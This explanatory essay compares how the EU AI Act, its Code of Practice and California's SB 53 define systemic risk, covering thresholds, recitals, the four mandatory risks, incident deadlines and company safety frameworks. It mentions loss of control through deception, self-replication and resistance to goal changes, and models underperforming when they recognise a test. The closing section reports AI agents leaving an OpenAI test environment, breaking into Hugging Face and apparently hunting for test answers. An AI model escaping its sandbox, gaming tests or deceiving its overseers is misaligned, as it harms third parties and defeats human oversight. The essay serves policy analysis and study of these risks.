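The EU AI Act can treat a model as having systemic risk before anyone has identified a harm. Under Article 51 in the European Commission's text, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes in any model trained using more than 10^25 operations. The Act also defines systemic risk by reference to those capabilities. A provider can therefore learn during training that its model has systemic risk before having to work out what that risk is.

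This depends on the assumption that greater capability brings greater risk. The European Commission's text of recital 111 simply states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". That is plausible for weapons and hacking, where attackers often lack the skill, but it is less plausible for disinformation, since a weaker model with a hundred million users might do more damage than a highly capable one with few.

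The Commission's power to designate a popular model below the threshold fits poorly with the definition of systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which such a model may not have. A provider could challenge its designation on that ground.

Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider contest the classification of a model that exceeds the threshold. The provider must submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, showing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The simplest argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission's guidelines suggest supporting this with actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's size, architecture and training data. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts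 the arguments, the provider must still notify it again if the facts change substantially.

A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 and gets benchmark scores far below the leaders' would have a good case that its model does not pose systemic risk, since the leading developers now use many times as much compute. The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few such cases, but there will be more each year that the threshold stays the same.

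A provider could also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being highly capable. This would be much harder to show for a general-purpose model, because the provider would have to rule out an open-ended set of harms. The first version of SB 1047 created the same difficulty for developers that wanted the bill's safety determination.

If the Commission has designated a model using the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.

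### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 of the Act gives the examples of systemic risk that the definition lacks. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. This one begins with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then lists factors that influence the risk, including how autonomously a model acts, which tools it can use and whether someone could remove its guardrails. It ends with a more specific list of dangers, which it attributes to "international approaches".

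| Danger in recital 110 | Closest match in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; other misuse counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control |
| Unintended problems of control, where a model departs from what humans intend | A model that evades the control of its developer or user |
| Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
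| Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Use of tools to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure | No separate item |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Only if the model evades control |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | None |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights | None |
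| A chain reaction that affects up to an entire city, field of activity or community | No separate item |

SB 53 also applies its severity threshold to every item on its list, while the recital has no threshold. The recital's chain reaction item comes closest to having one, but "up to" an entire city sets a maximum, not a minimum.

The recital's cyber item is much wider than California's because it covers a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, whether or not a person directs the attack. It therefore includes the human-directed ransomware attacks that SB 53 leaves out.

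The recital also includes two of the harms that Representative Lofgren thought SB 1047 neglected, discrimination and disinformation, but omits two others she named, environmental damage and job losses. A provider could still have to consider the omitted harms as effects on society as a whole, since the recital's examples are expressly not exhaustive.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, recitals aren't binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 1998 *Nilsson* case that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's provisions. So the Commission couldn't penalise a company for violating recital 110, but it could cite the recital as evidence that discrimination is the kind of risk the company should have assessed under Article 55.

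The recital is most useful where the definition is ambiguous. It counts against the strict reading of "specific to", because it lists discrimination, which weak models can also produce. It also supports counting a single biological attack as a systemic risk, since legislators would probably not have mentioned CBRN risks if they thought the value-chain requirement excluded them. A company could reply that the examples count only when they meet every part of the definition, and if the two conflict, the definition prevails.

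### Where the wording came from

Negotiators added systemic risk to the Act late. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, legal scholar Carey (2025) recounts how ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the Commission's original proposal and turned the negotiations toward "foundation models". In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring developers of these models, not only the most capable ones, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

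In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. The December compromise set light duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The definition kept most of the Parliament's list but dropped the environment, and democracy and the rule of law are now covered only if they fall under "the society as a whole". An undated draft in Algolia's *Article 52b* has nearly the final wording on contesting a classification but refers to "Article A(1)", a placeholder, so the negotiators apparently wrote the procedure before deciding where to put it.

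EU law already used the term "systemic risk" before the AI Act. In finance, it means the risk that a whole system breaks down. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 also requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks, and it lists several kinds without defining the term. The AI Act defines the term without listing kinds, though its Recital 110 mentions illegal content and democratic processes. Those examples resemble the Digital Services Act more than anything in California's law.

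Recital 110 doesn't name the "international approaches" behind its more specific list, but two are easy to recognise from the wording. The phrase about intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The declaration also described frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, in wording very close to that of Article 3(64).

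Most of the other items follow the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had published two days earlier. The G7 had taken much of its list from voluntary commitments that American AI companies made to the White House that July. The companies promised to test for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. This origin may be why the EU's list reads more like a list of things to test than a list of disasters.

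The EU copied the G7 text hastily in places. The original mentioned lower barriers to weapons "including for non-state actors". The EU dropped the reference to non-state actors but kept the word "including", so the recital refers to lower barriers "including for weapons development". This wrongly suggests that CBRN risks are mainly about something other than weapons. The item on cyber capabilities is missing a word.

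### The duties under Article 55

The definition matters because of the four duties in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", along with their sources;
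- document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it. A model that escaped during training could therefore be relevant even though no customer had used it. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market, and continue to assess and mitigate its risks throughout its life. The recital mentions internal or independent testing "as appropriate", so outside testers are optional. The European Commission explains that releasing a model as open source doesn't remove these duties.

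Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, which makes it stricter than SB 53's duty to publish a plan and follow it. A provider that found a serious risk and described it honestly, but did nothing about it, would break the European law. But the article doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. It also requires the authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, so the public may learn less about a company's assessments than it would in California.

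The Act does list harms in its definition of "serious incident", the term used in the reporting duty. The general definition, written for AI systems rather than models, includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. None of these has to be large in scale. A single suicide encouraged by a chatbot could be a serious incident, but the provider might reasonably doubt that it showed a systemic risk.

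Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main effect was to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not change the definition of systemic risk or the duties that depend on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists only three changes to Article 3, a new definition of "safety component" and two new definitions of smaller companies, and no amendments to Articles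 51 to 55.

The Digital AI Omnibus amendments left the providers' duties in Articles 51 to 56 unchanged, but they did change Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act. It now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators removed the power because, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, these codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists Articles 51 to 56 among the obligations left unaffected, which is right only for the providers' duties.

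The amendments also prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. A powerful model that produced such images in bulk could arguably have posed a systemic risk already, because it would violate fundamental rights at scale. But the systemic risk rules would only have required providers of the largest models to assess and mitigate that risk. Legislators knew exactly which harm they wanted to stop, so they banned it by name for systems of any size.

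### Is the definition too uncertain to use?

Carey argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a "proxy for uncertainty" about what general-purpose models might do, rather than as something measurable. He contrasts this with finance, where systemic risk usually means failures spreading between connected institutions. Financial regulators can study how closely banks' losses move together, and they can learn from the 2008 crisis. The risks in the AI Act come partly from how a model interacts with society, and Carey considers them speculative and diffuse. He cites a taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues that sorts them under 13 headings and lists 50 contributing factors.

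Carey thinks the threshold doesn't help much because it identifies which models the law covers but not which harms the law is meant to prevent. He describes the definition of high-impact capabilities as recursive because it only compares models with other models. He goes too far when he writes that the threshold "provides no certainty", since a company can calculate its training compute and will usually know whether it is covered, although it can't calculate which risks it has to look for.

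Some of the uncertainty would remain under any definition. SB 53 sets an exact casualty threshold, but nobody can measure the probability that a given model will help cause a disaster that large.

SB 53's closed list makes clear which risks a developer has to consider, while the EU's definition often doesn't. For example, under SB 53 a developer can ignore the risk that millions of people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, because it isn't on the list. Under the AI Act, that risk could qualify as systemic, as a foreseeable effect on public health that spreads through every app built on the model. But the provider could argue that much weaker chatbots also cause dependence, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Both positions are reasonable, and a company has to choose one before any court has ruled.

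Emotional dependence is also the best argument for an open definition. Recital 110, based on statements from 2023, doesn't mention it, yet the European Commission could apply the definition to it without waiting for a new law. The Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof". It says the Act's existing definitions already cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as calling other software, although the Act has no separate category for them. The Commission can change the compute threshold itself, but changing the definition of systemic risk would take the full legislative procedure, so a narrow definition might have stayed out of date for years.

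Legislators could instead have listed systemic risks the way the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III, which the Commission reviews every year and can amend. A list would have told providers what to assess and still let the Commission add new harms fairly quickly. But a provider could have ignored a new harm until the Commission added it, and for a harm like a pandemic, that delay could be too long.

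Carey also identifies a gap between models and the products built on them. The developer of a companion app that uses a frontier model has only light transparency duties if the app isn't a high-risk system, even though the harm would occur in the app. The model's provider must assess risks from the model's use but may know very little about the app. Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar point when they argued for regulating uses instead of models. Carey acknowledges that heavier duties for app developers could burden small companies.

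Carey's most convincing objection is that the Act leaves the content of systemic risk open, so model providers and the people who draft the Code of Practice decide much of it. He expects them to favour risks that engineers can quantify. There is some evidence for this in the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list for "potential consideration". More than a thousand participants, including academics and civil society groups, took part in the drafting, so industry did not simply write its own rules. But the Act's definition treats fundamental rights and public safety equally, and no legislator voted to give fundamental rights lower priority.

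## The EU Code of Practice: four risks every signatory must assess

The people who drafted the Code of Practice decided much of what "systemic risk" means in practice. A company that signs its Safety and Security chapter must always assess four risks from each model with systemic risk: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

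EU product laws usually leave this kind of detail to harmonised standards. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why that was impossible here. The duties applied a year after the Act entered into force, which left the standards bodies too little time, and AI safety was so new that few companies had established practices to standardise. The legislators therefore chose a code as a stopgap.

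Nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. According to CSIS, model providers made up 4% of the participants at the opening meeting, but they also had their own workshops with the AI Office, where CSIS expected the most relevant discussions.

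Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under Article 55, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company may also show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does so has no duty to assess the four risks as such, but it would have trouble persuading the Commission that it could ignore biological weapons.

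### What the four risks cover

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter describes each risk in a few sentences, without giving a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Three of the descriptions introduce examples with "including" or "includes". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so signatories must cover the examples and may have to cover more.

The CBRN item covers risks from enabling attacks or accidents. It includes models that make it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, and models that significantly increase the impact they could achieve. A trained virologist may not need help to make a pathogen, but a model that showed her how to make it spread faster would fall under the second part. The item would also cover a model whose faulty protocol led a well-meaning laboratory to release a pathogen by accident. It doesn't cover conventional explosives. It has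 no exclusion for public information, though a model that only repeats what is in a library book presumably doesn't make anything "significantly" easier.

Loss of control means humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Samwald and colleagues list ways this could happen, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The description doesn't require the model to do damage afterwards, although the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact. A stolen model probably falls outside this item as long as the thief can direct it, because a human still controls it. The chapter covers theft in its security rules.

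The item on cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" whether or not a person directs them, so it includes the human-supervised attacks that SB 53 leaves out. Critical infrastructure is only an example of a target. The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" exclude some attacks. Ransomware at a single dental practice isn't large-scale, and a crude phishing campaign against ten million people may not be sophisticated. A signatory would be unwise to rely much on an attack's crudeness to exclude it, because the Code's examples include using a model to scale attacks up.

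Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A single target, such as the head of a central bank, can therefore be enough. The definition excludes false statements that a model makes by mistake, because they are not strategic. It also excludes a chatbot encouraging one ordinary user to harm himself, because he is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. SB 53 has no similar item.

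### How signatories look for other risks

Every signatory must include the four specified risks in its list of systemic risks. To identify others, it starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which follow the Act's definition and range from public health to society as a whole. The appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, public mental health, economic security and the environment.

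The signatory then analyses where each risk might come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning or using software tools. Ten are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as making up facts or colluding with other AI systems. The others concern the model's properties and surroundings, including how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

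Finally, the signatory decides which risks are systemic. Appendix 1.2 repeats three conditions from the Act's definition, including that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatory also considers six characteristics of the risk, such as its speed and irreversibility.

For example, a signatory would probably put emotional dependence on chatbots on its initial list as a risk to public mental health, with the number of users and the model's ability to persuade as plausible sources. The signatory could then drop the risk by arguing that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It cannot use that argument to avoid assessing cyber offence, because the four specified risks do not have to meet that condition.

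The signatory does have to report to the AI Office how it identified risks, so it can't drop emotional dependence without leaving some record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says the Code expects providers to search for risks beyond the four.

The four risks also face stricter rules later. For each, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility seems reasonable for emotional dependence, which depends heavily on how people use a product and might not rise in steps with a model's capabilities.

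### Cyber offence from start to finish

A company preparing to release a model automatically has cyber offence on its list of risks to assess. It first develops scenarios of how the harm might occur. In one, a small criminal gang with little expertise might use the model to find an unknown flaw in software that 400 hospitals use, and then to write code that exploits it.

The company gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as research papers and records of past ransomware attacks. Then it tests the model, perhaps by giving it a copy of a hospital network to break into. The testers have to try at least as hard as the gang would. If the gang could retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, the testers must do so too. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must minimise the risk that the model deliberately performs badly because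 it recognises a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, or the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one. That earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, so it may never have gone through this process.

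The company next estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It may express these estimates as a percentage and a sum in euros, or use a label such as "moderate," which is easier to produce but much harder for others to check.

The company compares its results with its tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave an example of an unacceptable tier: a model that can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's hackers, at no greater cost than human experts. Our imaginary company might also have a lower tier for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software without expert help. It has to add a safety margin because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve later and safeguards may fail. A model that almost reached the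 lower tier therefore wouldn't automatically pass.

The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as delaying the release, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It could train the model to refuse requests for exploits, filter the answers, or give access only to vetted security firms at first. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. Filters on the company's servers would not work on a model that anyone can download, so the same capability might be acceptable in a hosted model but not in an open one.

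The company must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to show only favorable ones. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months.

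The weak point, as in SB 53, is that the company sets its own tiers and could set them very high. But it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office. Unlike under SB 53, it would also break its commitments if it released a model whose risks it had found unacceptable.

### How the list went from six risks to four

The chairs published three drafts before the final text. The first listed six types of systemic risk, according to summaries by the law firms Gilbert + Tobin and DLA Piper (*EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*). The draft required signatories to base their assessments on that taxonomy, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

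| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | On the list | On the list | On the list, with accidents added | On the list |
| Cyber offence | On the list | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Loss of control | On the list | On the list as "loss of human oversight" | On the list under its old name | On the list |
| Manipulation | On the list | On the list | On the list | On the list |
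| Automated AI research | On the list | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | On the list, if illegal | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw upon |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | An open question | To consider | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw upon |

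Automated AI research was the first risk to lose its separate category. The concern in November 2024 was that models doing AI research could greatly speed it up, with unpredictable results. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made this risk an example of losing human oversight in December 2024. The chairs' summary of changes to the taxonomy doesn't give a reason for the merger.

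The merger may have changed what signatories must assess. In the final text, "autonomously creating or improving AI models" appears only as one way humans might lose control. A laboratory's model might do a year's worth of research in a month while staff remain able to stop it at any time. That would have raised the concern in the first draft, but it may not count as loss of control. The ability to automate AI research is still on the list of sources, so a signatory could identify it as a separate risk.

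In December the chairs limited the discrimination risk to large-scale *illegal* discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, and excluded intentional misuse. Their examples included automated decisions about large numbers of people and biased patterns that pass from one model into many products. In March they took discrimination off the mandatory list.

The other risks to fundamental rights did not move this way. Privacy was never one of the listed risks, and in December it was already among the additional risks that signatories only had to consider.

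The chairs also rewrote the item on manipulation twice. The December version covered large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, with election interference as an example. The March version covered people making decisions they would not otherwise have made, causing significant harm on a large scale, and it named large-scale fraud. The final version covers beliefs as well as behaviour and doesn't mention fraud. A model that helped criminals deceive a million pensioners would probably still count, since it would distort the behaviour of a large population through deception.

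### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament objected that the chairs had made fundamental rights optional. The objection was easy to understand, because the March draft listed risks to those rights under the heading "other types of risks for potential consideration". The Act also supported the objection, since it treats fundamental rights and public safety equally and mentions discrimination in Recital 110.

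"Optional" was a slight exaggeration even under the March draft, which still required signatories to select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But each company would decide for itself whether discrimination met that condition, so a company that didn't want to assess it could easily decide that it did not.

In the third draft, the chairs gave two reasons for leaving risks off the list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They mentioned the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection, digital services and digital markets.

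The first reason has some merit, since a small and simple model can discriminate against job applicants. But a small model can also write propaganda, and manipulation stayed on the list. The difference may be that personalised persuasion over a long conversation improves a lot with a model's capabilities, while discrimination often doesn't. However, a more capable model may also be trusted with more decisions, and its biases would then affect more people.

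The second reason is strongest for a single employer's hiring tool, which the employer can test. It is weaker when thousands of employers use tools built on the same model, because each employer can correct its own product but only the model's developer can correct the model. The 2026 amendments also weakened this argument by delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Those rules were not yet in force when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

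Carey's prediction that drafters would favour risks engineers can quantify does not explain this change very well, because researchers can measure discrimination in a model fairly directly, and certainly more easily than loss of control.

Industry had the opposite complaint, that the list went beyond the Act. *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, also found that the first draft introduced obligations the Act did not contain. The Act has no list of risks that every provider must assess. But Article 56 calls for codes of practice to help identify the type and nature of systemic risks, and Recital 116 says that the Code should help establish a taxonomy of them. The AI Office cited both in a note in the second draft. Most of the final list also appears in some form in Recital 110.

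In the same note, the AI Office also pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, and suggested that the list might ultimately belong in the office's own guidelines. This was a sensible concern, because a list in a voluntary code gives companies a reason not to sign. The final list still stayed in the Code.

The final text gives the critics part of what they wanted. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, but signatories must now draw on the examples when they compile their own lists of possible risks, rather than consider them only "as appropriate". The chairs also added new sources of risk, including capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) accordingly counts fundamental rights among the risks that signatories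 must use to compile their lists, and describes the four specified risks as needing particular attention.

How much this helps depends on how the Commission interprets "specific to the high-impact capabilities". In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they feared that the Act's compute threshold would soon cover far more models. Their interpretation would make it easier for a company to leave discrimination out.

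### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on what happened.

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights |
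| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

The time runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report covers basics such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days.

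These triggers are much broader than the four specified risks. A company must report even a single death if it knows, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the death "directly or indirectly". Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversations with a companion app built on a company's model, and the company learns of it from a newspaper. It may well have to report the death within ten days, even though another firm made the app.

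The 15-day deadline also applies to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the text doesn't require the breach to be large or even serious. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected one woman because of a bias in the model, the company might have to report it, even if it had earlier decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

The rules are this broad because the chairs adapted them, in the third draft, from Article 73 of the Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Under that article, an injury to one person counts even if no one else is hurt. In that draft, published in March, the ten-day deadline applied to grave harm to a person's physical integrity. The final text limits it to deaths and puts other serious harm to health under the 15-day deadline.

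The two-day deadline applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so it might not cover a power cut that engineers repair within a day. If a cyberattack caused the power cut, the company would still have to report it within five days. Companies must also report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, which SB 53 does not require.

Signatories can't avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents, because they must check sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. They must also tell users and other firms about any direct channels for reporting problems. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no deadline of their own, but signatories must take them into account when identifying risks and may have to update a Model Report after one.

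### How the Code is to change

The safety chapter sets no date for its review. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate updates, which signatories would have to sign, according to the third draft. In an appendix to that draft, the chairs recommended a comprehensive review every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also wanted a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten large-scale irreversible harm, but had not worked out how it would work and asked for suggestions.

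They repeated both recommendations when the Code came out and asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism alongside it. They thought a regular review could be less thorough than the nine months of drafting they had just finished. Harmonised standards may eventually replace the Code in any case.

The AI Office can respond to a new danger before then by issuing guidance, which signatories must use in interpreting the chapter. It can also publish information about the danger, which signatories must take into account, where relevant, when they list possible risks. Adding a fifth specified risk would require revising the Code, and companies would have to agree to the revision.

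## How developers and regulators have applied the two lists

Companies do most of the work of applying SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk, and they have to turn phrases like "expert-level assistance" into something a tester can measure. Officials faced their first serious case in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI notified the EU, but California's emergency office said the company had no duty to notify the state.

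### What companies did with the listed harms

The largest developers wrote safety frameworks before either law required them. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a pause. Five frameworks from 2025 show the companies' priorities as the laws arrived: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Companies have since revised some of them.

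| Framework | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; other aspects left for research | Dropped as a category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Thresholds for automated AI research; exploratory levels for undermining human control | Threshold |
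| Anthropic, May 2025 | Thresholds | Under investigation, no threshold | Thresholds for automated AI research | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on how often a model answers dangerous biological and chemical questions | Similar limits | A limit on how often a model lies in a test | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds | None | None |

Biological and chemical weapons got the fullest treatment, and nuclear and radiological weapons got less, although both laws list all four together. OpenAI left nuclear and radiological weapons for further research. That is defensible for nuclear bombs, because the hardest part of making one is getting the fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply, but the argument is weaker for radiological devices.

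OpenAI's framework also set a much higher threshold for harm than California's law. It defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's threshold is 50 people or $1 billion. A company could honestly conclude that its model wouldn't help anyone kill thousands without asking whether it might help someone kill 60. This may not matter much for pathogens, because one that can kill 60 people can often kill many more. It matters more for cyberattacks, because a $2 billion attack is quite plausible, while one costing hundreds of billions would be far worse than any so far.

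Of the harms on both lists, developers addressed loss of control least thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic approached it mainly through automated AI research, which is only one way it could happen. xAI used a published test of whether a model lies when pressured to, and accepted any model that lied less than half the time. That limit is lenient, and the test measures lying, which is quite different from escaping a server.

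Only Google DeepMind had a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in an earlier version of its framework but removed it in April 2025, choosing to handle it through its product usage rules instead. A company writing only for California can leave manipulation out because SB 53 doesn't list it. The EU Code requires signatories to cover it, so most of these companies had to add it somewhere.

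A developer could use one document for both laws with some additions, since the Code's four risks include most of SB 53's list. A model that commits extortion or theft on its own, however, might not come under any of the four. Developers also have a reason to keep separate documents, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow whatever framework it publishes, which makes an ambitious promise in that framework a legal risk. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. The new framework covered CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage by AI and loss of control, including two subjects for which the older policy had no separate threshold.

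Companies can also change their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 permits such changes if the company publishes the new version and its reasons.

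Thresholds sometimes affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. SB 53 does not require a pause at any particular level of capability, and OpenAI itself chose the threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it.

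### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the framework's required safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions.

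The Midas Project, a watchdog group, interpreted a sentence in OpenAI's framework as applying the safeguards to any model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and said it had meant only models that could also work on their own for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported The Midas Project's reply that, even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is." The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

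Nobody disputed any part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The attorney general would have had to prove only that OpenAI hadn't done what its framework said, not that the model could help kill 50 people. That makes the duty fairly easy to enforce against a company that writes its framework clearly, but a vague framework gives the company a better defence. The Midas Project's argument about clarifying the rules first doesn't fully solve this, because SB 53 sets no standard for how precise a framework must be.

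California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had worked on the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### Hugging Face and California's four kinds of incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and the agents apparently went looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

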